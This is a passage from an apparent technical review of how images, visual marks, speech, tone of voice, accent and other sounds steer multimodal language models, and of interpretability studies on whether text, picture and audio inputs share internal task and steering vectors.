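| Claude Opus 5 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training with hidden labels | 78.1 |

The gain shrank sharply when the researchers stated the rule in the same training examples. Adding conversations about several images to the training also helped little. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 18.9% after its usual training, 21.5% with those conversations added and 39.7% with the new examples. Some of the improvement may come from the training resembling the test, since both include arithmetic with numbers in pictures.

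Scores also vary widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.6% on a task with shapes and 95.1% on one with palindromes, but 36.1% on one with clocks. A perfect average may not be possible, because a single demonstration can fit more than one rule. For example, a picture with the numbers 2 and 2 and the label 4 fits both addition and multiplication.

### Marks, colours and mood

A drawn mark works together with a typed question. If the question is "Which point is closer to the camera?", the marks A and B show which two points to compare. Typed coordinates could do the same. Moving a mark can change the answer but not the task, so marks steer a model in a narrower sense than instructions or demonstrations do.

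Models are sensitive to how a mark looks as well as where it is. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16 variations in the colour, shape, size and labelling of the marks. Style alone changed accuracy on the same images and questions by up to 21%. On one task, changing the marks from red to blue reversed the ranking of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Layout has a similar effect on text prompts. The study did not measure how much a mark helps compared with a description in words. It also included none of the current leading models, but Kelly and colleagues' exam does cover them and has a group of questions about arrows, circles and pointing.

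The colour of text in an image can affect how a model judges it. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) coloured the positive and negative words in images of short texts. This often shifted how Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics2-8B judged the sentiment, although the words had not changed.

The mood of a picture can have a similar influence. In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B a neutral paragraph with either an emotional picture or the same picture edited to remove the emotion. They patched activations between the two runs and measured how often the reply expressed the emotion. Patching was most effective at the image tokens in early layers, at the text of the query in middle layers, and at the last token in late layers, where it raised the rate by 17.3%. The picture's mood thus seems to reach the reply through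 the text of the query.

It is harder to tell whether this is a change of tone. Zhang and colleagues had another model extract emotional words from each reply, so a plain statement that the man in the picture looks angry could count as much as an angry reply. Only the angry reply would show that the picture had steered the model's tone.

A game avoids this ambiguity, because the model's choice doesn't describe the picture. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, while looking at an unrelated picture of kind or selfish behaviour. Qwen2.5-VL defected in about 60 of 200 rounds with pictures of kindness and 77 with pictures of selfishness. Four of the other models shifted in the same direction, but Llama 3.2 did not. Pixtral-12B also defected much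 more with either type of picture than with none (126 and 147 rounds, compared with 74), so the presence of an image can matter more than what it shows.

Adding "Ignoring the image" to the prompt clearly reduced the difference between the effects of kind and selfish pictures only in GPT-4o. Having the model reason step by step worked better, and in Qwen2.5-VL it cut the average difference between paired pictures from 16.5 rounds to 4.4. All six models are now old, and Ong could test the effect of reasoning only on the three open ones. Ong used ordinary illustrations, but people can also optimise an image to change a model's behaviour.

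## Speech and other sound as prompts

When someone talks to a model, the recording captures their mood, their accent and any background noise along with their words. Any of these could steer the reply.

### The same instruction, typed and spoken

*Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) gave two models the same instructions in typed and spoken form. Its dataset, DOWIS, contains ten wordings of the prompt for each of nine tasks in each of 11 languages. Specialists in each task wrote the prompts in English, native speakers translated them, and 19 people read them aloud into their own phones and laptops.

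| Task and measure | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, typed | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, spoken | Phi-4 Multimodal, typed | Phi-4 Multimodal, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error, %) | 12.6 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 332.4 |
| Translating text (quality) | 81.4 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 47.0 |
| Translating speech into text (quality) | 80.2 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 57.8 |
| Answering questions about speech (similarity to reference) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 36.5 | 11.2 |
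| Summarising text (similarity to reference) | 44.4 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 40.9 |
| Summarising speech (similarity to reference) | 45.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 35.7 |
| Dividing a recording into chapters (accuracy of boundaries) | 15.2 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Reading text aloud (word error, %) | 30.1 | 28.5 | – | – |
| Translating speech into speech (quality) | 72.1 | 72.1 | – | – |

Word error is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. Wrong and missing words can account for at most 100 points, so at least 232 of Phi's 332 points must come from added words. For Qwen, the text translation row is the most informative. Only the instruction was spoken in that task, so the model can't have confused it with a second recording, but quality still fell by ten points.

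Poor recordings could have caused the gap. To check this, Züfle and colleagues had Whisper transcribe every spoken prompt and compared the transcripts with the written versions. The word error rate was 12.7% overall, and 13 to 26% in four languages where Qwen did much worse with spoken prompts. They conclude that the recordings were intelligible and that Qwen has trouble following spoken instructions. But Qwen may mishear words that Whisper recognises, so the check can't show whether Qwen misheard an instruction or failed to follow it. Having Qwen transcribe each prompt and then giving it the transcript as text would distinguish these two problems.

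The results for speech output may reflect the language of the prompts more than the type of output. Every prompt was in the language of the desired output, and Qwen can speak only English, so all the prompts for the last two tasks were in English. Qwen also showed a small gap in answering questions about speech, which used only English too, although it showed a larger one in dividing recordings into chapters. Phi's results are also harder to interpret because it accepts speech in only six of the 11 languages. The researchers left out the other five only for transcription, so half of Phi's spoken prompts for translation were in languages it doesn't support.

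The transcription averages can't cover all 11 languages either, because the paper reports word error rates above 100% for Qwen in Czech and Swedish, even with typed prompts. The wording of a prompt mattered at least as much as whether it was spoken or typed. With typed and spoken prompts combined, Qwen's word error rate in transcription was 10.5% for formal wordings and 21.6% for short ones.

Newer models follow spoken instructions better. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) tested 14 models on spoken Mandarin, with instructions about the content, style or format of the reply. Qwen3-Omni followed 73.3% of them, compared with 33.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen3-8B followed 60.8% when given an automatic transcript of the speech, but VocalNet2-8B, a speech model built on Qwen3-8B, followed only 42.4%. There seems to be no published comparison of typed and spoken instructions for the leading voice models of late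 2026.

### Losing and restoring the ability to follow instructions

A text model may lose some of that ability when developers adapt it to audio. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier work found that models trained only to transcribe speech attend to the speech and ignore typed instructions.

Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Speech-IFEval*, measured the loss by adding rules to typed requests about recordings. For example, a model had to transcribe a clip and write everything in capital letters. A model can obey such a rule even if it mishears every word. For comparison, the original text model received the same request with a transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion. If $F$ is the share of rules a model follows, the forgetting rate is

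$$\Delta = \frac{F_{\text{speech model}} - F_{\text{text model}}}{F_{\text{text model}}}$$

The share fell from 74.1% to 36.9% in SALMONN, a forgetting rate of −50.2%, and from 64.7% to 29.2% in LTU-AS. In DeSTA2 it fell only from 92.5% to 89.2%, a forgetting rate of −3.6%. DeSTA2's developers had trained it on replies generated by the original text model, so the training put little pressure on it to change how it responds.

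SALMONN also provides causal evidence. Its developers adapted the language model by adding a small set of weights, and Lu and colleagues reduced the strength of these weights to an eighth. The forgetting rate shrank to −8.1%, but accuracy at identifying a speaker's gender fell from 72.5% to 1.5%. Guessing between two answers would score far higher, so the model must mostly have stopped naming a gender. The added weights that helped SALMONN with audio tasks were therefore also interfering with following instructions.

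Adding a format rule to the prompt could change a model's judgement of the recording. Qwen2-Audio recognised emotions correctly 67.5% of the time with the plain request, but only 39.5% with a format rule. GPT-4o graded the answers, so overly strict matching probably doesn't explain the drop.

In *IFEval-Audio*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also checked whether the content of the responses was correct. Their 280 items pair a typed instruction with speech, music or environmental sound. GPT-4o's audio version followed 68% of the instructions, Phi-4 Multimodal 53% and Qwen2-Audio 30%. When the instruction specified a format such as JSON, GPT-4o used that format 92% of the time but got the content right only 70%. These scores don't measure forgetting, because Gao and colleagues did not test the text models that the audio models were built on.

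One way to avoid forgetting is to leave the language model's weights alone, as the Frozen system did for images. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, trained only the projector between a fixed audio encoder and a fixed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the language model a caption of each recording with no instruction, saved its reply, and trained the projector so that the recording would lead to the same reply. They argue that a perfect match without instructions guarantees a match under every instruction. With $h$ for the recording's vectors, $i$ for an instruction and $y$ for a reply, the argument rests on

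$$p(y \mid h, i) = \frac{p(i, y \mid h)}{p(i \mid h)}$$

If the model gave every text the same probability after the recording as after the caption, the right-hand side would be the same for both. But training matches these probabilities only for the kinds of text that appear in the replies. "Answer in JSON" is a very unlikely continuation of a caption about birdsong, so the formula guarantees little about how the model will respond to that instruction.

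Still, the method worked fairly well. On the instruction-following part of the MMAU-Pro benchmark, two versions scored 62.9 and 72.6, compared with 61.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 95.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores ranged from 59.4 to 72.6 across five encoders paired with the same fixed language model. Keeping the language model's weights fixed therefore doesn't fully preserve its ability to follow instructions, because the audio vectors can still interfere.

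Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, restored the ability by arithmetic on weights. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on 30,000 hours of speech, without any instructions, and then added the difference between the ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base version:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + 0.85\,(\theta_{\text{speech}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

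The resulting model answered 86.6% of spoken questions correctly on a science test, compared with 78.5% for the instruction-tuned model trained on the same speech and 83.3% for a pipeline that transcribed the questions for the original text model. However, the new model also depends on a transcript. Whisper supplies the words as text, and the speech tokens add only five measurements per word, covering its pitch, length and loudness.

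### Tone of voice

The same model can rely on a speaker's words and overlook their tone. When Du and colleagues asked it which word a speaker had stressed, it tended to reason about which word should be stressed in that sentence. It considered the actual stress only when they forced its reasoning to begin with "Based on the prosody". With that opening, its F1 score was 60.8, compared with 43.0 for GPT-4o's audio version.

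Models can often predict which words are emphasized from the text alone. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) sorted words into three levels of emphasis and found that text models could predict the level with up to 68.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the best speech model. A model can therefore seem to use tone when it is using only the words, so a fair test has to keep the words the same across different tones.

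Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, ran such a test on eight models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They recorded 353 questions and tasks in four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated tone of voice. The same synthetic voice spoke all four versions of a question. The table's first two columns show how accuracy changed when only the tone or only the wording became frustrated. In separate calls, the models had to ignore the words and label the tone as neutral or frustrated. The last two columns show how often they chose "frustrated" for neutral words in a frustrated tone, and for recordings of actors sounding very angry.

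| Model | Frustrated voice (points) | Frustrated wording (points) | Frustrated voice noticed (%) | Acted anger noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.0 | +1.0 | 1.1 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −0.9 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | +7.7 | +2.6 | 1.7 | 94.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −2.6 | −3.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +1.0 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
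| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | −2.0 | −0.2 | 3.1 | 96.9 |

Only MiMo-V2.6-Flash changed by more than chance would explain. The effect was about three standard errors from zero and positive in all four kinds of task, which makes luck a less likely explanation, even with eight models tested. It's unclear why a frustrated voice should improve answers, particularly when the model almost never labelled that voice as frustrated.

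The frustration was subtle enough that ten people who heard 15-second excerpts classified only 65.3% of them correctly. They labelled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. The models classified 48 to 50% of the same excerpts correctly. Luo and colleagues could probe the activations of the two open models, and probes on the middle layers of the audio encoders distinguished frustrated from neutral speech with 67% and 69% accuracy. At the position where the model answers, the probes' accuracy was 61% in Qwen2.5-Omni and about chance in MiMo-Audio.

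Some models were more sensitive to tone when the words expressed the same emotion. A more agitated voice made Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni more likely to choose the label "frustrated" when the words already expressed frustration, but not when they were neutral.

The tasks came from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following, so the right answer never depended on the speaker's mood. Accuracy on them can't show whether a model would apologise more to the angry caller with a late parcel. Other work gives some reason to doubt that it would. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) cites a study that found speech-to-speech models largely "tone-deaf" to emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. It also points out that the right answer to the same words can depend on the speaker or the setting, so giving the same reply every time is not always good.

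*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) compared hearing a speaker's tone with reading a description of it. Four open models classified recordings in which the same words formed a question or a statement, or expressed different emotions. Each model received the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a typed note describing the tone. In seven of 11 combinations of model and dataset, the recording helped less than the typed note even though the tone could be read from the model's late layers. In one of those seven, the recording didn't help at all. The prompts asked about the tone, so the study didn't test whether tone also acts as a cue to the style of a response. But if models underuse tone even when asked about it, they seem unlikely to make full use of it otherwise.

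### Accent

An accent shouldn't normally change an answer, but it could if a model mishears the words or associates the speaker with a group. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) collected replies to the same request spoken in six accents and had a language model pick the most and least helpful of the six. Over 238 such sets, the reply to the Eastern European accent came last 52 times and the reply to the Chinese accent 45 times, compared with about 40 expected by chance. No accent differed significantly from mainstream US English overall, although differences were clearer within individual models. Comparisons of how respectful two replies were ended in a tie 88% of the time.

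*VoiceBBQ* (2025) compared US and British accents on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. In Qwen2-Audio, changing the accent moved accuracy by at most 3 points in each of seven categories. LLaMA-Omni was similarly stable in six of them. In the seventh, which combines race with social class, switching from the US to the British accent raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 63.4% when the context settled the answer, and lowered it from 99.7% to 83.9% when it did not. The model seems to have committed to an answer more readily with the British accent. Because such a large shift appeared in only one category, the result needs to be replicated before it counts as a general effect of accent.

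A speaker's accent may affect the length and relevance of replies more than their correctness. Klejch (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, tested six accents with voices of two perceived genders and found that length and relevance varied with the combination of accent and gender. Overall, the measured effects of accent are small and depend on the model.

### Demonstrations with recordings

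Recordings paired with answers can show a task without describing it. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from such prompts in stages. In the first stage, each demonstration had a recording, a task description, a format rule and a correct answer. The second stage dropped the format rule, and the third also dropped the description, leaving only recordings and answers. They tested five open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on transcribing speech, recognising emotion and identifying the speaker's gender. The first two stages also included general questions about audio.

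Demonstrations mainly improved compliance with the required format. When the prompt stated the format rule, a single demonstration raised Phi-4 Multimodal's compliance from 60.1% to 98.6%. When the prompt contained only recordings and answers, compliance averaged 96.6%. Task accuracy hardly changed between one and eight demonstrations, and in the last stage it was mostly lower than when the prompt described the task.

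Piao and colleagues ran two further experiments to test what Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 took from the recordings. When they shuffled the answers among the recordings, emotion recognition stayed about the same, gender recognition got worse only in Qwen with many demonstrations, and transcription became noticeably worse. In the second experiment, they blocked the models' attention to either the recordings or the answers in the demonstrations. Transcription failed in both cases. Accuracy on emotion and gender fell almost to zero without the answers but usually stayed well above zero without the recordings.

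Piao and colleagues conclude that models use demonstrations mostly to learn the possible labels and their format. This result was almost inevitable for emotion and gender, because the models had learned these tasks in training and labels such as "male" and "female" reveal which task is meant, so the recordings could add little information. Random labels likewise did little harm on familiar text tasks in Min and colleagues' experiments. As with SALMONN, an accuracy near zero suggests that the models had mostly stopped giving valid labels.

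In transcription, the answers are ordinary sentences, and only comparison with the recordings shows that they are transcripts. Transcription was also the task where pairing the recordings with the right answers clearly mattered. Both models could transcribe well from recordings and answers alone, without a typed request, which is decent evidence that audio demonstrations can steer a model towards a task it can already do.

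*AudioICL-Bench* (2026) is designed to test whether audio examples in a prompt can teach a model a new rule. Existing tests mostly use familiar tasks, so they can't show whether a model has learned a rule or recognised one it already knew. The benchmark's tasks cover the content of speech, patterns in other sounds, and the order or timing of events.

Demonstrations can also improve transcription. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened when the recordings in the prompt came from the same speaker or language variety as the recording to be transcribed. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (2026) treats this as adapting to a new domain rather than learning a new task. The demonstrations supply information about the speaker's accent or vocabulary that a typed instruction could convey only in part.

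### A voice sample as a prompt

It is even harder to describe a particular person's voice in words. A request for "a low, slightly hoarse voice with a Scottish accent" fits thousands of people, whereas a short recording can identify one. Speech synthesisers such as VALL-E, which *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced, use such a recording as a prompt:

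1. The system converts the sample into a sequence of discrete sound codes, $\tilde c$.
2. It turns the transcript of the sample, $\tilde x$, and the new text, $x$, into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and joins them in that order.
3. It puts $\tilde c$ where the model's own output would begin, as if the model had already spoken the first part of the text.
4. The model predicts the codes that come next, and a decoder turns them into sound.

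At each step, the model computes

$$p(c_t \mid \tilde x,\ x,\ \tilde c,\ c_{1:t-1})$$

The most likely continuation of a recording is more speech by the same person, so the model reads the new text in that person's voice. Using a different recording changes the voice but not the words, and the model's weights stay fixed. The recording therefore acts as a prompt that sets how the new text is spoken.

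A sample also contains features that the user may not want to copy, such as its rhythm and background noise. When the sample and the new text are in different languages, *CosyVoice* (2024) leaves the sample's transcript and codes out of the language model's input, so that the rhythm and intonation of the sample's language don't carry over. A later component, which turns codes into sound, copies the voice instead, because it still receives the sample and a vector that represents the speaker.

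These systems are trained to synthesise speech, so a general voice assistant may not treat a sample the same way. It might instead reply to what the person in the recording says.

### Sound without speech

Little evidence exists on whether music or environmental sound can act as an instruction. Published studies mostly test whether models understand sounds or whether sounds interfere with their responses. A direct test could pair a doorbell with replies in French and a dog's bark with replies in German, then play one of the sounds with a new question and check whether the model replies in the matching language.

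Sound can make models less accurate, but a general drop in accuracy isn't steering. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) added irrelevant audio to text problems that models could solve without it. Silence, synthetic noise and environmental sounds all lowered accuracy and made answers less stable, and longer or louder audio had a larger effect. Silence was as disruptive as synthetic noise, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the presence of extra audio rather than its content. Larger models were less affected.

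*BoSS* (2025) comes closer to a test of steering. It adds a cough, laugh, sneeze or throat-clearing before or after a spoken question. A good reply should answer the question and respond to the sound, for instance by showing concern about a cough. The cough would then be a cue for the style of the reply, like an angry tone.

Models often miss such cues. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025), a survey of tests for audio models, reports that models frequently neglected other sounds when a question required combining them with speech. In *MultiVox* (2025), a Gemini model did much better than the others at using background sounds and music, with 54% accuracy. *CARES* (2026) tests whether models can tell how speakers react to a sound, which again treats the sound as content.

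*VocalBench-zh* notes that some voice systems first detect when someone is speaking and discard the rest of the audio. In such a system, a sound like a doorbell can't steer the model, even one that could understand it, because the sound never reaches the model.

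## Whether text, images and sound act through the same internal mechanisms

A model may reply in French whether the instruction to do so is typed or in a photographed note, but it may process the two inputs differently. One hypothesis is that every kind of input can produce the same internal representation of a task, which later layers then act on. The other is that each modality has its own mechanisms, which training has led to give similar answers. Researchers test these hypotheses by moving activations between modalities and by comparing the components that matter in each.

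### A shared hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, put forward a general version of the first hypothesis. They took the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain combines what arrives through sight, hearing and the other senses. In a language model, early layers would map each kind of input into a common space, middle layers would work in that space, and the last layers would turn the result into output. If so, the activation $h$ for a picture should be more similar to the one for its own caption than to the one for an unrelated caption:

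$$\mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{picture}},\,h_{\text{caption}}) > \mathrm{sim}(h_{\text{picture}},\,h_{\text{other caption}})$$

On average, this held for 1,000 pictures in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, and for 1,000 sound clips in SALMONN, where labels such as "duck quacking" replaced captions.

Wu and colleagues also used words to change the models' activations, because similarity alone doesn't show that a model uses the common space. They showed Chameleon a picture containing two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with a vector computed from the words for colours. The model then reported the new colour instead of the old one. The second colour served as a check, because a word that had just leaked into the answer would have affected both colours. In SALMONN, vectors from English animal words changed whether the model judged that a sound came from a mammal.

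However, similarity between whole activations is a crude measure. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings with descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry" in three audio models. Whether the recording and the description had the same label explained at most 9.7% of the variation in cosine similarity. Most of the rest came from labels that were similar to everything. In the feed-forward units most specific to each label, a match explained 9 to 92% of the variation, so the alignment exists but involves a small part of each activation.

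These experiments concern content rather than instructions. A model could use a shared representation for a patch of red and the word "red" but separate ones for a pictured instruction and a typed one.

### A task from words, applied to pictures

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) tested whether tasks also transfer from text to images. They used six tasks: naming a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. For each task, they gave a model five text examples, such as "Greece" with the answer "Athens", and saved the task vector at the colon before an answer. They then inserted this vector at the same layer and the matching position in a run that contained only a picture, such as a flag. The table shows average accuracy, where 1 means every answer was right. Always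 giving the most common answer in the examples would score 0.14.

| How the model got the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only, no task | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Text examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Vector from text examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Vector from image examples | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

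The single vector worked better than the full prompt it came from, even though a usable task vector must already have been present in the prompt run, since a picture can't change the activations of the text before it. With the full prompt, the model tended to caption the picture or repeat part of its input, so it evidently didn't bring the task to the position where it computes the answer. Patching put the task there directly, and the model could then carry it out on a picture. Someone who saw only the replies to the full prompt would have concluded that tasks learned from text don't carry over to pictures.

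In three further tasks built from ordinary questions about photos, Luo and colleagues used long written descriptions of photos as the text examples, and that failure did not occur. Idefics2 scored 0.63 with the examples in the prompt and 0.69 with the vector. A long description may resemble a picture's content enough for the model to continue the pattern, unlike a single word such as "Greece".

In Idefics2, the text vector's advantage over image examples is also narrower than the averages suggest, because it comes from one task. When naming an animal's young, the model scored 0.62 with the text vector and 0.12 with image examples. On the other five tasks, it averaged 0.48 with the text vector and 0.49 with image examples. In Mantis-Fuyu, the text vector did better than image examples on all six tasks. Even where the text vector only roughly matches image examples, its performance is strong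 evidence that the later layers can use it on visual input.

Much of this ability seems to predate the visual training. Luo and colleagues took task vectors from Mistral, the text model on which Idefics2 is based, and inserted them into Idefics2. Accuracy was 0.52, within a point of the result with Idefics2's own vectors. Vectors from typed instructions worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and averaging the two kinds gave better results than the examples alone.

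An instruction's vector could override a different instruction in the prompt. When the prompt asked for one piece of invented text, such as a book title, and the system prompt asked for another, such as a company name, Idefics2 attempted the system prompt's request 6% of the time. Inserting that request's vector raised the rate to 65%. For conflicting rules about format, the difference was smaller, at 49% with the system prompt and 59% with the vector.

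The model's activations also went through similar stages with text and image examples. Decoded with the logit lens, the activation at the last colon resembled the colon itself for the first half of the layers, then a word for the task, and an answer only in the last tenth. In the middle stage of the capitals task, both kinds of example produced "headquarters" and "cities". For the flavours task, text examples produced "flavor" and "taste", but image examples produced "yes", "none" and "anger". The images apparently gave rise to a much less distinct representation of that task.

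These experiments moved tasks from text to pictures. For images as prompts, the opposite direction matters more.

### Steering vectors in both directions

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which have 7 to 34 billion parameters. These models generate text and images with the same weights, one token at a time, so the researchers could add the same vector while generating either one.

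For each of eight concepts, they computed one vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited pictures. Gemini 3.7 Flash then compared steered and unsteered outputs and chose the one that showed more of the concept. The researchers averaged its success over a range of steering strengths to get a score $S$ for each vector, and measured how much of the native effect a transferred vector recovered. For pictures, this was

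$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{S(\text{text vector on pictures})}{S(\text{picture vector on pictures})}$$

In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered on average 84% of the native effect on pictures and 74% of the native effect on text. The results by concept, averaged over the three models and several ranges of layers, were less even:

| Concept | Text vector on pictures | Picture vector on text |
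|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Values above 1 can result from a small denominator and don't mean that the transfer was exceptionally good. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the picture vectors steered pictures only about half as well as in UniAR. Vectors for left and right failed to transfer, but in most settings they didn't work in their own modality either, so there was little effect to transfer. The main exception was UniAR, where the picture vector had a moderate effect on pictures but none on text.

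Zeng and colleagues suspect that UniAR showed the strongest transfer because its image tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, while the other two models' tokens are designed to reproduce pixels. If so, some of the sharing comes from the encoder rather than from the language model.

Vectors for features that exist in only one modality had stranger effects. In UniAR, a vector for formal rather than colloquial language gave people in pictures more formal clothes. A vector for the difference between English sentences and their French translations added mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and signs with French-looking nonsense words. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter text and express confusion. These are selected examples, but they suggest that a vector carries a concept's associations from one modality to another rather than translating the concept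 exactly. A picture that steers a model towards "French" in this way might therefore produce a reply about Paris instead of one in French.

Vision-language models that take images only as input show similar transfer. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion vectors computed from text to the image tokens in Qwen3-VL. The log-probability of the matching emotion rose by 6.07 on one set of images and 4.77 on another, nearly as much as with vectors computed from images. InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3 gave comparable results.

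Text vectors can also improve answers. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors for ideas such as counting and spatial relations from text models and added them to vision-language models built on those text models. Accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose by up to 7.3 percentage points, while the best of 30 typed prompts changed it by between −2.0 and +2.0. The spacing between scores suggests a test of 150 questions, so the largest gain is about 11 answers. In PaliGemma2-3B, adding the vector to the text tokens alone gave the full 7.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the image tokens alone, so the vector may have mostly helped the model handle the question rather than process the image.

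### Far apart but pointing the same way

Even if text and pictures share directions, a happy picture and a happy sentence do not have similar activations. In UniAR's middle layers, Zeng and colleagues found that the average activation for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Text and pictures were also separate in the other two models. In Idefics2, Luo and colleagues found that the activations of the examples also grouped by modality, although the task vectors grouped by task.

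An example with three numbers per activation shows how this can happen. The first depends on the modality, the second on the emotion, and the third on a feature that only pictures have, such as bright light in happy scenes.

| | Sentence | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (−25, 1, 0) | (25, 1, 2) |
| Sad | (−25, −1, 0) | (25, −1, −2) |

The happy picture is 4.5 away from the sad picture and 50 away from the happy sentence. Subtracting sad from happy removes the first number, which leaves steering vectors of $(0, 2, 0)$ for sentences and $(0, 2, 4)$ for pictures. The cosine between them is

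$$\frac{0\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 4}{2\,\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.45$$

which is close to the 0.47 that Zeng and colleagues measured for emotion in UniAR. Adding the sentence vector to the sad picture gives $(25, 1, -2)$. A later layer that reads only the second number will now treat the picture as happy, although the third number still belongs to a sad one. The vector works without moving the picture anywhere near the sentences.

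The example would also pass Wu and colleagues' test, because the happy picture is slightly closer to the happy sentence (50.04) than to the sad one (50.08). Evidence of relative similarity is therefore compatible with almost complete separation between pictures and sentences, and the word "hub" suggests more mixing than these measurements support.

A vector can also transfer between modalities without sharing a direction with its counterpart. In Emu3.5, the text and picture vectors for every concept except colour were nearly perpendicular, yet many still worked across modalities. The emotion vectors that steered Qwen3-VL so well had a cosine of only about 0.24 with the vectors from images. Across Zeng and colleagues' three models, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was a modest 0.38. Later layers probably respond to more than one direction for the same concept, so two different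 vectors can have the same effect on the output.

Some changes seem to carry over poorly between text and images. Zeng and colleagues cite work in which researchers edited a fact in a model of this type through text, and the change mostly failed to appear in the images it generated. They also cite an earlier study in which text vectors steered images well but image vectors had little effect on text. That study mainly used a model with partly separate weights for text and image output, which may account for the difference.

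### The same question, different components

A model may use different attention heads and feed-forward units for text and images even if the two share vectors. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the components that three vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters use to answer the same question about a text and about a picture. The five tasks were counting objects, simple arithmetic, finding an object by its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, the model saw either a list of words or a picture of the objects, followed by a question such as "How many bananas are there?"

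For each task and modality, the researchers estimated how much every attention head and feed-forward unit contributed at each position. They kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when they replaced everything else with activations from a prompt with another answer. On average, this set contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. They then measured the overlap between the two sets as the share of their combined components that appeared in both, adjusted for chance:

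$$\frac{\mathrm{overlap} - \mathrm{overlap}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{overlap}_{\text{random}}}$$

The average was 18%. It was nearly zero at the tokens of the list or picture, 12% at the tokens of the question, and 38% at the last token, where the model answers. The 12% is surprising because the words of the question were nearly the same in both cases.

Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the text and picture circuits. The circuits worked almost as well with the question components swapped, and swapping the components at the last token also reduced performance only slightly. Swapping the components that process the list or picture reduced performance to the level seen with random components.

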